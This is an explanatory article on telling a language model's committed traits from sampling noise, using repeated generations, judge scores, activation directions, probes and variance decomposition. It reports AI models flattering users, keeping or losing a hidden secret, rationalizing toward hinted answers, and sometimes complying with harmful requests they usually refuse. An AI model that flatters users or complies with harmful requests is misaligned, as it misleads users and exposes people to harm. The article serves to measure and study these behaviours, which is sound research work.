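# Telling a committed trait from sampling noise in language models: repeated generations and activation scores

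## Traits, samples and activation scores

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It usually gives different answers when asked the same question twice, because the software around the network picks each word partly at random. This makes it hard to tell from one answer whether a model has a trait, which is a behavioural tendency such as refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A sycophantic answer could come from a model that flatters users in 99 runs out of 100 or in only 3.

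To tell a committed trait from sampling noise, a researcher can run the same prompt many times. Each complete response is a sample, or generation, and the share of samples that show the trait is the expression rate. The researcher can score each sample on its text and on the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing that text. Research on repeated runs has mostly been separate from research on activations. No single paper appears to describe the whole procedure, so any account of it has to draw on several.

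### How a model produces a response

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, which gives the probability of every possible next token based on the text so far. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-word response therefore takes several hundred draws, and one unlikely draw near the start can change everything after it.

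A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The network first computes a raw score z for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the usual formula, with T for temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In an invented case with only two tokens, "Yes" has a score of 2 and "No" has a score of 1. At a temperature of T = 1, "Yes" has a probability of 73%. This rises to 88% at T = 0.5 and falls to 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of "Yes" approaches 100% and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Top-k and top-p sampling, two other common settings described in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), cut off the unlikely end of the distribution. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose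 probabilities add up to more than p.

An expression rate therefore depends on both the model and its decoding settings. In the invented case, the model answers "No" in about a quarter of the draws at T = 1 and never under greedy decoding, although the network and the prompt are the same. A single run at temperature zero can hide a 73 to 27 split between answers.

Random draws on a computer come from a pseudorandom number generator, and the seed is the number that starts it off. The same seed, prompt and settings should reproduce the same response, and a new seed gives a new sample, but in practice this holds only roughly. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) traced the differences to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition can change with the hardware and with how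 many requests the machine processes at once (the batch size). The team ran four models under greedy decoding on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In one example, the token "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one run, while "have" led by 0.01 percentage points on another, and the two responses diverged at that token. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and zero at 32-bit precision.

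Companies that host models unintentionally add to this variation. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes on his blog an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab that attributes the effect to changing server load, which changes the batch size. Rounding matters most when the next token is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a significant effect on token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one near 0 or 1.

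With some current models, researchers cannot choose the temperature. According to LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many companies' models, a request to Claude Fable 5.1 with a non-default temperature returns an error. Researchers studying such a model have to use the provider's temperature and generate enough samples to measure how much the outputs vary.

### One response as one draw

Shanahan and colleagues made the point with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays the answering side thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chat model told to think of an object without naming it does nothing of the kind, on their account: it generates each yes or no so as to fit the answers already given, and many objects remain possible all the while. The test is to give up, ask what the object was, and then regenerate that last response. The model will sometimes name a different object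 that fits all the earlier answers equally well. If it had fixed an object at the start, this could not happen. (They add that the problem is easy to repair, for instance by having the model write the object down in a monologue that the user does not see.)

Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, turned the argument into a classroom exercise, with a button that asks the same question again after the same history. In his worked case, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the conversation had established that the object was man-made, and the next question was whether it was relatively small. Sixteen samples gave 14 "Yes" and 2 "No". The original game had continued from "Yes" and ended at a lamp. Tufino continued from one of the "No" answers and ended at a car, which a user who saw only the first game would have had no reason to suspect. This is a single case with a prompt that he deliberately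 left open, so it shows that a different sampled answer can lead to a different object, but not how often that happens.

The same reasoning applies to traits as well as objects. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) treat each response as one realization of a random variable, so a single response cannot characterize how a model behaves. Their method is to fix the model, prompt and settings, run the prompt N times in fresh sessions, and group responses that mean the same thing. A group of n responses has an estimated probability of n/N. They concede that nobody outside the company running a closed model can verify that repeated calls to it are statistically independent.

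People who work with these models seem to have learned something similar from experience. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers, ten of them doctoral students, about how they judge outputs on open-ended tasks. Participants found single outputs misleading and often drew five to ten to see how much they varied. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times, looking for rare behaviour. Participants had no agreed way to say how much two texts differ, so most read the outputs and formed an impression. The sample is small and was recruited by word of mouth, but people outside research are probably no more careful.

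### Judge scores

Researchers usually give each response to a second language model, along with a description of the trait, and ask for a numerical rating, called the judge score. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini rate the altruism of Qwen 2.5-7B's responses in simple economic games on a scale from 0 to 100. In the Dictator Game, for example, Qwen receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player.

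The judge rates what a model writes, which can differ from what the model does. Sun and Zhang also artificially pushed the model's internal state towards altruism. In a game about making amends for a past loss, the strongest push tripled the altruism ratings but raised the sum offered by only 50%. After a similar push towards forgiveness in a trust game, the model wrote at length about rebuilding confidence, which the judge rated as very forgiving, but it sent less money to the player who had let it down. When a response contains a decision, that decision should therefore be scored separately.

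### Building a trait direction

The second kind of score comes from activations, the vectors that a network computes at each layer for each token. Researchers usually look for a trait direction, a line through activation space along which responses with the trait differ from responses without it. Sun and Zhang built one for altruism.

1. They wrote a one-sentence description of altruistic responses and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 50 moral dilemmas, on matters such as charitable giving and helping coworkers.
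2. They put ten different instructions in front of each dilemma, five that call for altruism and five that call for self-interest. That makes 500 prompts.
3. GPT-4.1-mini rated the responses. Sun and Zhang kept only those pairs in which the altruistic response scored 50 or more and the self-interested one scored below 50, since a model does not always follow its instructions.
4. They ran each response through Qwen again, recorded the activations at every layer, and averaged them over the tokens of the response.
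5. At each layer they subtracted the self-interested average from the altruistic average within each pair, then took the mean of the differences. They settled on layer 20 of 28, where the effects were stable.

An activation score for a new response is the projection of its average activation onto this direction. The average activation is multiplied by the direction, number by number, and the sum of the products is divided by the direction's length, which puts the score in the same units as the activations. Sun and Zhang skip the division, which changes the scale of the scores but not their ranking. In an invented example with two dimensions (real activations have thousands), two altruistic responses have average activations of (5, 4) and (7, 6), and their self-interested partners have (1, 2) and (3, 2). The differences are (4, 2) and (4, 4), which average to a trait direction of (4, 3), with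 length 5.

| Invented response | Average activation | Projection onto (4, 3) | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the altruistic pair members | (6, 5) | 24 + 15 = 39 | 7.8 |
| Mean of the self-interested pair members | (2, 2) | 8 + 6 = 14 | 2.8 |
| New response A | (5, 5) | 20 + 15 = 35 | 7.0 |
| New response B | (2, 3) | 8 + 9 = 17 | 3.4 |
| New response C | (2, 9) | 8 + 27 = 35 | 7.0 |

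A scores near the altruistic mean and B near the self-interested mean. C gets the same score as A despite lying far from every response used to compute the direction, because a projection does not measure differences perpendicular to the direction. A high score is evidence of the trait only to the extent that new responses otherwise resemble those used to compute the direction.

Sun and Zhang give two kinds of evidence that the direction is related to behaviour. Instructions that raised the judge's altruism ratings also raised the average projection. And when they added three times the direction to the activations during generation, a technique called steering, the average gift in the Dictator Game rose from $15 to $55. Steering away from altruism worked badly, and strong steering of this kind increased the offers in two games. Responses without any instruction also had projections about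 as low as responses with selfish instructions. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be selfish by default, or that selfishness may lie along a different direction, in which case a low altruism score does not mean a selfish response. They compare averages for different instructions, which does not show whether the projection can pick out the generous responses among fifty samples for one prompt.

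The score depends heavily on where in the text the researcher measures activations. Averaging over the tokens of a response, as above, gives a response-averaged score, one per sample. A prompt-end score uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, before any response exists. Either score can also come from a probe instead of a projection. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. Whether these scores are stable from one occasion to the next is a separate question.

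### Two readings of "committed"

A model is committed on a prompt if nearly every sample shows the trait or nearly every sample lacks it. It is undecided if outcomes differ materially between samples. Tufino's model was undecided about the size of its object, with answers split 14 to 2, but he reports steadier answers about whether the object was man-made.

On the behavioural reading, a committed trait is one that appears at a rate near 0 or 1, and for many purposes this is enough. A company with a million users can use the rate to estimate how many of them will get a deceitful answer, without knowing what happens inside the network. The internal reading also requires a state inside the model that fixes the outcome before the model writes it. Someone who hopes to block a bad response before it appears needs this state to exist and to be readable. So does someone who wants to explain the rate,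 perhaps because the test prompts differ greatly from the ones that will matter later.

Outward consistency is weak evidence for a state of this kind. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly pick one of ten numbers and answer yes/no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation into a side branch and asked there which number the model had picked. The number GPT-4o reported changed in 43% of turns on average, and at least once in every dialogue, while the judge found no contradictions in its public answers. The temperature was zero, so the changes came mainly from the growing conversation rather than random sampling. Luo and colleagues call what they measured an internal belief state, but that term is too strong because they recorded only the model's answer to one more question and did not look at activations.

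Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested whether a model can keep a secret when it has somewhere to store it. Four turns into a game of Hangman, they split the dialogue into branches. In one they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked about candidate words that all fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed its own word and no other. When the reasoning text from earlier turns was discarded, as it is in ordinary chat interfaces, four open models passed in 2 to 12% of games. When the reasoning was kept, they passed in 82 to 98%. Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model which sees only the public conversation cannot do the task, since its reply has the same distribution whichever word is the secret. However, the proof assumes that the secret can vary. A model that picked "jazz" in every game could pass with no memory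 at all, and would count as committed on the behavioural reading.

Sampling begins only after the model has processed the prompt, so the activations at the last prompt token, and therefore the prompt-end score, are identical in every sample, apart from rounding. If the samples diverge, those activations cannot have settled the outcome. At most, they encode the probability of each outcome, and the outcome is fixed at some point during the response. If the samples all agree, the prompt did settle the outcome, but the agreement does not show which activations were responsible or whether the trait direction played a part.

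## How repeated samples and activation scores separate commitment from indecision

### From one sample to ten

Suppose that a committed model gives sycophantic responses to a prompt in 95% of samples and an undecided model does so in 50% (both rates are invented). A single sycophantic response then favours commitment by a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9 to 1, which is weak evidence. A researcher who thought beforehand that one model in ten was committed (odds of 9 to 1 against) should still put the odds at almost 5 to 1 against after seeing that response.

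If the samples are independent once the rate is fixed, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten sycophantic responses in ten samples favour commitment by 1.9¹⁰, or about 613 to 1. A response without the trait has a probability of 0.05 under commitment and 0.5 under indecision, so each one divides the ratio by ten.

| Samples with the trait | Rate of 0.95 against 0.5 | Rate of 0.95 against 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
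| 10 of 10 | 613 to 1 for 0.95 | 5.6 to 1 for 0.95 |
| 9 of 10 | 32 to 1 for 0.95 | 1.2 to 1 for 0.95 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.7 to 1 for 0.95 | 4 to 1 for 0.8 |
| 7 of 10 | 11 to 1 for 0.5 | 19 to 1 for 0.8 |

The right-hand column shows how much the 613 depends on using a model that shows the trait half the time as the alternative. If the alternative is a model that shows it four times out of five, ten out of ten is only modest evidence of commitment.

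A confidence interval doesn't require a rival hypothesis. The usual formula takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but at ten out of ten the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this formula for small samples. In their simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 observations. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval excludes rates that would make the observed result too improbable. For ten out of ten, its lower bound is the rate p at which p¹⁰ = 0.025, which is about 0.69. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary and prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which start at about 0.72 here. All three intervals include 0.75, so ten out of ten is compatible with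 a model that lacks the trait in a quarter of its samples.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, more directly estimate the probability that a prompt's rate exceeds a threshold such as 95%. They give each prompt's rate a Beta distribution and update it with the counts. Starting from a uniform prior, ten out of ten gives a 43% probability that the true rate is above 95%. Zero out of ten is also inconclusive, because a model that deceives users in 5% of samples shows no deceit in ten samples about 60% of the time. Garcia-Lorite and Merino list unobserved rare outcomes among the limits of their method.

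Multiplying likelihood ratios also assumes that errors are independent, but the judge's labeling errors may not be. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) considers one language model answering the same yes/no question repeatedly, and points out that its answers may share systematic errors. Suppose that on 5% of prompts the judge mistakes ordinary politeness for sycophancy every time. Then an undecided model gets ten positive labels out of ten on about 5% of prompts, instead of 0.1%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 613 to about 12. Reading a few of the responses would help more than drawing ten new ones. If the judge is itself random, the measured rate depends on both the model and the judge, as Kher and colleagues note.

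### What variance adds to the rate

For yes/no outcomes, variance adds no information beyond the expression rate. If a response with the trait counts as 1 and one without it as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the expression rate. A rate of 0.5 always gives a variance of 0.25, and a rate of 0.95 always gives 0.0475.

Graded judge scores are different. Ten responses rated 50 out of 100 have the same mean as five rated 0 and five rated 100, but the first set has a variance of zero and the second a variance of 2,500. The first model is consistently lukewarm, while the second flatters the user completely or not at all. (A row of 50s could also come from a judge that gives 50 whenever a response is hard to rate, which is a reason to read some of them.)

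The variance doesn't show how the scores are distributed, though. Five scores of 21 and five of 79 have a variance of 841. Ten scores at even steps from 5 to 95 have a similar variance, 825, but don't form two groups. A plot of the scores shows the difference. It can also help to score whether the trait appears separately from how strongly it appears when present. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) does this for AI agents on tasks, with a yes/no outcome for each run and a graded score for the runs that succeed.

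### Variance within and between prompts

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observes that nobody can ask a person the same question twice under identical conditions, because people cannot forget their earlier thoughts. A language model has no such memory between fresh sessions, so researchers can measure how much its answers to one prompt vary, separately from the differences between prompts.

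The separation takes a few lines of algebra. Let Yᵢⱼ be the score of sample j for prompt i, let μᵢ be the true average for that prompt, and let μ be the average over all prompts. Then

Yᵢⱼ − μ = (Yᵢⱼ − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − μ)

Squaring both sides and averaging over samples and prompts gives the total variance on the left. On the right there are two squared terms and a cross term, 2(Yᵢⱼ − μᵢ)(μᵢ − μ). For any one prompt the second bracket is a constant and the first averages to zero, so the cross term disappears. What remains is

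total variance = within-prompt variance + between-prompt variance

The within-prompt variance, W, is the variance of samples around their prompt's mean, averaged over prompts. The between-prompt variance, B, is the variance of the true means across prompts. For yes/no outcomes, W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and B is the average of (pᵢ − p̄)², where pᵢ is the true rate of "yes" for prompt i and p̄ is the overall rate.

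Nobody observes the true means. A researcher has the average of K samples for each prompt, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that this average has a sampling variance of its own, equal to the prompt's variance divided by K. The observed averages therefore spread out more than the true ones, by W/K on average. If V is the variance of the observed averages, the corrected estimate is

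B = V − W/K

Here W must be the unbiased estimate, which divides each prompt's sum of squared deviations by K − 1. The correction is needed however many prompts are used, because every prompt contributes the same bias. Wang tested this by estimating the between-problem variance of the difference between two models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The ground truth came from 1,000 real answers per problem from each model. With five answers per problem and no correction, the estimate had a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

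To illustrate the split, suppose two models each answer 20 prompts ten times. Model A shows the trait in every sample on ten prompts and in no sample on the other ten. Model B has a 50% chance of showing it in each sample on every prompt, so its counts vary by chance: 2 out of 10 on one prompt, 3 on three prompts, 4 on four, 5 on four, 6 on four, 7 on three and 8 on one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
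| Overall expression rate | 50% | 50% |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the observed prompt averages (V) | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Within-prompt variance (W) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Between-prompt variance (V − W/10) | 0.25 | 0 |

With one sample per prompt, both models would show the trait on about ten of the 20 prompts, and a researcher could not tell them apart. Ten samples per prompt show that Model A is committed on every prompt and Model B on none. Without the correction, a researcher might look for a reason why Model B showed the trait in 8 samples on one prompt and 2 on another, when sampling alone accounts for all of that spread.

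The split also changes the standard error of the overall rate if the aim is to generalize to new prompts. Treating all 200 responses as independent, which Miller warns against, gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points for both models. The standard error computed from the prompt averages is still 3.5 points for Model B but 11 points for Model A, whose 200 responses contain no more information about new prompts than 20 would.

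Rerunning the whole test and recording only its overall score is a poor way to measure W, the sampling noise. Wang simulated 100 questions with five coin-flip answers each and estimated the noise both from the five overall scores and from the spread of answers on each question. The estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the per-question estimate.

Sampling noise can account for different shares of the variance in two traits of the same responses. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked twelve models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten wordings of the request and 100 samples of each. Repeated runs of the same model and wording accounted for 10.56% of the variance in the ideas' originality and 33.70% of the variance in their number. The wording accounted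 for 36.43% and 4.22%, respectively. A model found to be consistent on one trait therefore can't be assumed to be consistent on another.

Separating commitment from indecision requires repeated samples. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) examines 16 models that rated school lessons and divides their errors into parts due to the model, prompt, lesson and rating task. The remaining error mixes random noise with the effects of particular combinations of all four. A model might rate one lesson badly on one task under one prompt, and a single score cannot show whether it would do so again.

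### Why the intraclass correlation does not measure commitment

The intraclass correlation (ICC) condenses the split into one number:

ICC = B / (B + W)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of total variance that comes from differences between prompts. Model A has an ICC of 1 and Model B has an ICC of 0, so the ICC appears to measure commitment. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes the ICC as a measure of how consistently AI agents behave, and follows a common scale on which 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor.

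A third invented model, Model C, shows the trait in all ten samples on 19 of the 20 prompts and in nine out of ten on the last. It is as committed as a model could reasonably be. Its W is 0.005, and its V is 0.000475, slightly less than W/10. The corrected B is therefore just below zero, which researchers round up to zero, so the ICC is 0. Model B, which has a 50% chance of showing the trait on every prompt, gets the same ICC. If Model C had shown the trait in all 200 samples, its ICC would be zero divided by zero. The ICC can detect commitment only when prompts differ, because a model that is committed in the same direction everywhere has almost no variance to divide.

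This can happen with real models too. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a test for AI assistants. GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time and had an ICC of 0.304, while GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time and had an ICC of 0.629. They conclude that GPT-5 is much more consistent. But their published variances imply a within-question variance of about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5, so the answers of GPT-5 varied about twice as much from run to run. GPT-4o has the lower ICC because it failed almost every question, which left little difference between questions. (They do say that a low ICC can mean that the tasks differ too little in difficulty, though they don't apply this to GPT-4o.)

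Their estimates also fall as the number of runs grows. GPT-4o's ICC on these questions is 0.428 with two runs per question, 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute this to early overestimates of the differences between questions. These overestimates probably occur because their formula for B omits the W/K correction. Given the 64-run figures, that omission alone would produce an ICC of about 0.48 with two runs and 0.35 with eight, close to what they found.

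The choice of prompts can change the ICC even when the model stays the same. If a researcher gives Model B another 20 prompts on which the trait never appears, its ICC rises from 0 to 0.33, although it still shows the trait at random half the time on each of the first 20. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* addresses a version of this problem by subtracting each task's average score before pooling tasks, since differences between tasks would otherwise inflate the ICC.

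Temperature can also change the ICC. Miller gives an example in which a model answers true/false questions with a single token, and the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At the normal temperature, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6, so the ICC is 1/3. At temperature zero, every probability becomes 0 or 1, so W falls to 0, B rises to 1/4 and the ICC becomes 1. Wang found a similar shift in real comparisons between models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Differences between questions made up most of the variance at a temperature of 0.2, and sampling noise made up most of it at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

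Each prompt's expression rate is a better guide. One simple summary is the share of prompts on which all samples agree. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) uses this rule, calling a model "behaviorally uncertain" on any prompt with mixed outcomes. However, this share depends on the number of samples. With ten samples, a prompt with a true rate of 0.95 gives mixed outcomes 40% of the time, and a prompt with a true rate of 0.8 looks unanimous 11% of the time. Kher and colleagues make this sampling uncertainty explicit by counting the prompts whose rate probably exceeds a threshold.

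Kher and colleagues' method can be too cautious because it treats prompts as independent, which they describe as a practical starting point. Model A had ten prompts for which all ten samples were positive. The method gives each of these prompts a 43% probability of having a true rate above 95%, so the expected number above that threshold is only about four. But if all ten had a true rate of 90%, the probability of a hundred positives in a hundred samples would be about 3 in 100,000. A statistical model that shared information across prompts would find much stronger evidence of commitment in the same data.

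### Prompt-end scores can only predict the rate

A prompt-end score is the same for every sample of a prompt, apart from rounding, so its spread across samples can't be used to measure commitment. An ICC computed on prompt-end scores would be close to 1 for any model, including one that chooses its answer at random on every prompt.

Rounding noise is largest for middling token probabilities. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites the same pattern for "yes" or "no" answers, and the softmax function is part of the reason. A change of 0.01 in the gap between two raw token scores moves a probability of 0.5 by 0.0025 but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.0001. Answer probabilities would therefore vary more on undecided prompts even if the activations were equally noisy everywhere. This extra variation results from the outcome being undecided and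 is not evidence of two competing states inside the model.

A prompt-end score can still predict which prompts have high expression rates. Two studies found such predictive information in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) trained linear probes on activations from before the visible reasoning and could predict whether a model would call an external tool. The study also steered the model with these early activations, since later ones already reflect the text of the reasoning. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trained probes at the same point to predict motivated reasoning, in which a model argues toward an answer that a hint in the prompt suggested.

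A probe can predict a trait accurately across prompts even if the model is not committed on any of them. Suppose the model shows the trait in 80% of its responses to half the prompts and in 20% of its responses to the other half, and the probe predicts these rates perfectly. A common measure of a probe is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen response with the trait scores higher than one without it, with ties counted as half. This probe has an AUC of 0.80, which many researchers would call good, yet on every prompt the model sometimes shows the trait and sometimes doesn't. To find out whether the probe has detected commitment or only a tendency, the researcher has to sample each prompt repeatedly and compare the scores with the rates.

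Because the measured rates are noisy, even a perfect prompt-end score could have a correlation with them of at most √(B / (B + W/K)). In Miller's example, where B is 1/12 and W is 1/6, this limit is 0.58 with one sample per prompt and 0.91 with ten. A correlation of 0.5 between a prompt-end score and single outcomes might therefore come from a nearly perfect score, or from a mediocre one on prompts where the model is more settled.

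### Response-averaged scores reread the text

The prompt and the text of a response determine its response-averaged score, apart from rounding, because the activations at any token depend only on the prompt and the text so far. A researcher can save a response, run it through the model a week later and get the same score. Scores vary between samples because the responses differ, so a score is not independent evidence about its response.

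The judge score and the response-averaged activation score both depend on the same text. If a response begins "What a wonderful idea", the judge will rate it as flattering, and the activations will probably move along the sycophancy direction because the model is processing flattering words. The two scores can therefore agree on all ten samples without the activations revealing anything beyond the text. Multiplying the 613 to 1 ratio from the judge's labels by a similar ratio from the activation scores would count the same evidence twice.

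The activation score can still be useful because it may pick up something that the judge's instructions leave out, and it takes little extra compute once the response has been generated. To show that it adds information to the judge's score, a researcher needs an outcome that neither score uses, such as how much money the model gives away in a game.

If ten responses share the same first sentence, their activations over that sentence are identical and can differ only from the first token where the texts do. The informative stretch runs from that token until the trait is visible in the words. If activation scores from this stretch separate the responses that later turn out sycophantic from the rest, and a judge that sees the same stretch cannot, then the activations contain information that the judge did not find in the text. In that case, the feature predicts the trait rather than only detecting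 it.

Averaging over tokens hides how the score varies within a response. A response that scores 8 over its first half and 2 over its second averages 5, the same as a response that scores 5 throughout. In a 500-token response that otherwise scores 2, a ten-token compliment that scores 8 raises the average only to 2.12, even though a user might remember the compliment best.

### Reading the two kinds of score together

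When a prompt is sampled repeatedly, the text labels are either steady (nearly all the same) or mixed. The activation scores, averaged over each response, can be clustered around one value, split into two groups, or flat (spread over a range without groups). These combine into six patterns, each with an obvious interpretation and at least one alternative.

| Text | Activation scores | Obvious reading | Rival explanation | Check |
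|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Clustered | The model is committed on this prompt | The scores reflect the topic, or the temperature was too low to show variation | Score responses on the same topic that lack the trait; sample at the temperature that users get |
| Steady | Split | The model has two ways of showing the same trait | The direction tracks length, format or language, or the judge misses half the cases | Compare the lengths and formats of the two groups; use a second judge |
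| Steady | Flat | The trait is always present but varies in strength | The direction has little to do with the trait on this prompt | Compare the activation scores with graded judge scores |
| Mixed | Clustered | The responses differ in a way that the direction does not capture | The responses are alike and the judge's labels are noisy | Have the judge rate each response several times |
| Mixed | Split | The model is undecided and each response goes one way | The scores only reread the text, or the groups do not match the labels | Match groups to labels; score the text before the trait is visible |
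| Mixed | Flat | The trait varies by degree and the yes/no threshold cuts through the range | Responses change course midway and averaging blurs them | Use graded judge scores; plot the activation score token by token |

The mixed and split pattern is the easiest to overinterpret. Any direction that responds to flattering words will produce two groups of activation scores whenever half the responses flatter the user, so two clean groups do not by themselves show that the model has two internal states, one of which determines each response. A further control is to run the same responses through a second model that did not write them and check whether its activations separate the groups equally well.

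The steady, clustered pattern supports commitment in the behavioural sense, but the activation scores add little to that evidence. If all 50 samples get the same label, the rate is high regardless of the activations. The scores are more interesting when they disagree with the labels, because at least one of the two measurements is then picking up something other than the trait.

### An example with four prompts

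Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chat model is sycophantic about users' work. She writes four prompts that each ask for an opinion on a flawed piece of writing, and draws ten responses to each at the default temperature. A judge rates every response from 0 to 100, and she counts 50 or more as sycophantic. She also has a trait direction for sycophancy. On earlier responses, the response-averaged score along this direction had a mean of 7.2 for sycophantic responses and 3.0 for the rest. All the numbers are invented.

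| Prompt | Sycophantic | Judge scores | Prompt-end score | Response-averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 10 of 10 | 80 to 95 | 6.8 | 6.9 to 7.6 |
| Business plan | 5 of 10 | Five of 90, five of 10 | 5.1 | Five near 7.2, five near 3.0 |
| Cover letter | 5 of 10 | Five of 55, five of 45 | 5.0 | 4.8 to 5.3 |
| Proof | 0 of 10 | 0 to 10 | 2.9 | 2.7 to 3.2 |

The overall rate is 50%, which describes neither the poem nor the proof. The variance of the prompt averages is 0.125 and the within-prompt variance is 0.139. Subtracting a tenth of the within-prompt variance from 0.125 gives a corrected between-prompt variance of about 0.111. The ICC is 0.111/0.25, or 0.44. This is poor reliability on the scale that Mustahsan and colleagues use, even though the model gave the same outcome every time on half the prompts.

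For the poem, ten sycophantic responses out of ten rule out a rate of 0.5 but are consistent with rates down to about 0.69. She draws 30 more responses, and 29 are sycophantic. With 39 out of 40, the exact lower bound rises to 0.87, and the data are about 200 times as likely under a rate of 0.95 as under 0.8. That is good evidence of a strong tendency to flatter poets, though it does not quite establish a rate above 0.95. She has only ten samples for the proof, where the upper bound is 0.31. If an occasional sycophantic response about mathematics would matter, she needs more samples there too.

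The prompt-end scores rank the prompts in the same order as their rates, but with four prompts, two of them tied, a random score would do this one time in twelve. More importantly, the business plan and the cover letter have almost the same prompt-end score and the same rate, even though the model behaves differently on them. It praises or criticizes the business plan outright, with a standard deviation of 40 points in the judge scores, while it is lukewarm about the cover letter every time, with a standard deviation of 5. A prompt-end score halfway between the two reference means cannot distinguish these cases.

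She then has the judge rate each response to these two prompts five more times. Every label on the business plan stays the same, so the mixed outcomes there are real differences between responses. On the cover letter, most labels change at least once, as expected with scores so close to the threshold of 50, so its mixed outcomes come mostly from where the threshold falls.

For the business plan, the activation scores split the responses exactly as the judge's labels do. All ten responses restate the plan in slightly different words before giving any opinion. When she averages the activation scores over these opening sentences alone, the responses that later become sycophantic mostly score higher, and the best cut-off classifies eight of the ten correctly. This is weak evidence, because coin flips would get eight or more right about 5% of the time even with a cut-off fixed in advance, and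 she chose hers after seeing the data. She can fix the cut-off now and test it on new responses to the business plan. For the cover letter, more samples would only give a more precise estimate of how often a lukewarm response scores above 50.

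## Refusals that change when the same prompt is run again

Refusal is a convenient trait to test with repeated samples, because a harmful request has a fairly clear outcome and safety tests often record only one response to each. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful requests 20 times each on four open models. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got different kinds of answers across runs. Some of these changes come from the model's random sampling, but a researcher has to separate out those caused by the judge that labels the responses or the computers that run the model before calling the model undecided.

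### Twenty runs of each request

The four models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests. Larsen ran each prompt at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five seeds at each, producing 70,080 responses in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response REFUSE, PARTIAL (a hedged answer with warnings) or COMPLY. A prompt "flips" if its runs get more than one label.

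The Safety Stability Index (SSI) can be read as the share of a prompt's runs that got its most common label. For example, if 20 runs gave 14 refusals, 4 partial answers and 2 compliant ones, the index would be 14/20, or 0.70. A prompt whose label never changes scores 1. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8, which was true of 6.7% of prompts for Gemma and 12.0% for Qwen 2.5. The index measures only consistency, so a model that complied with every request would get a perfect score.

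Refusals were less stable at higher temperatures. Averaged over the models, 7.8% of prompts flipped within five runs at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, while the mean SSI fell from 0.977 to 0.942. If prompts that never flipped score 1, those that did must have averaged about 0.70 at both temperatures, so their runs were about as evenly split at temperature 1 as at temperature 0.

Larsen also found that prompts with higher compliance rates had lower stability, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70, and he concludes that models "waver" on borderline requests. But much of this correlation comes from how the two measures work, because these models refuse most of the requests in every run, which gives a compliance rate of 0 and a stability index of 1. From there, more compliance lowers the index until the model complies in half of the runs.

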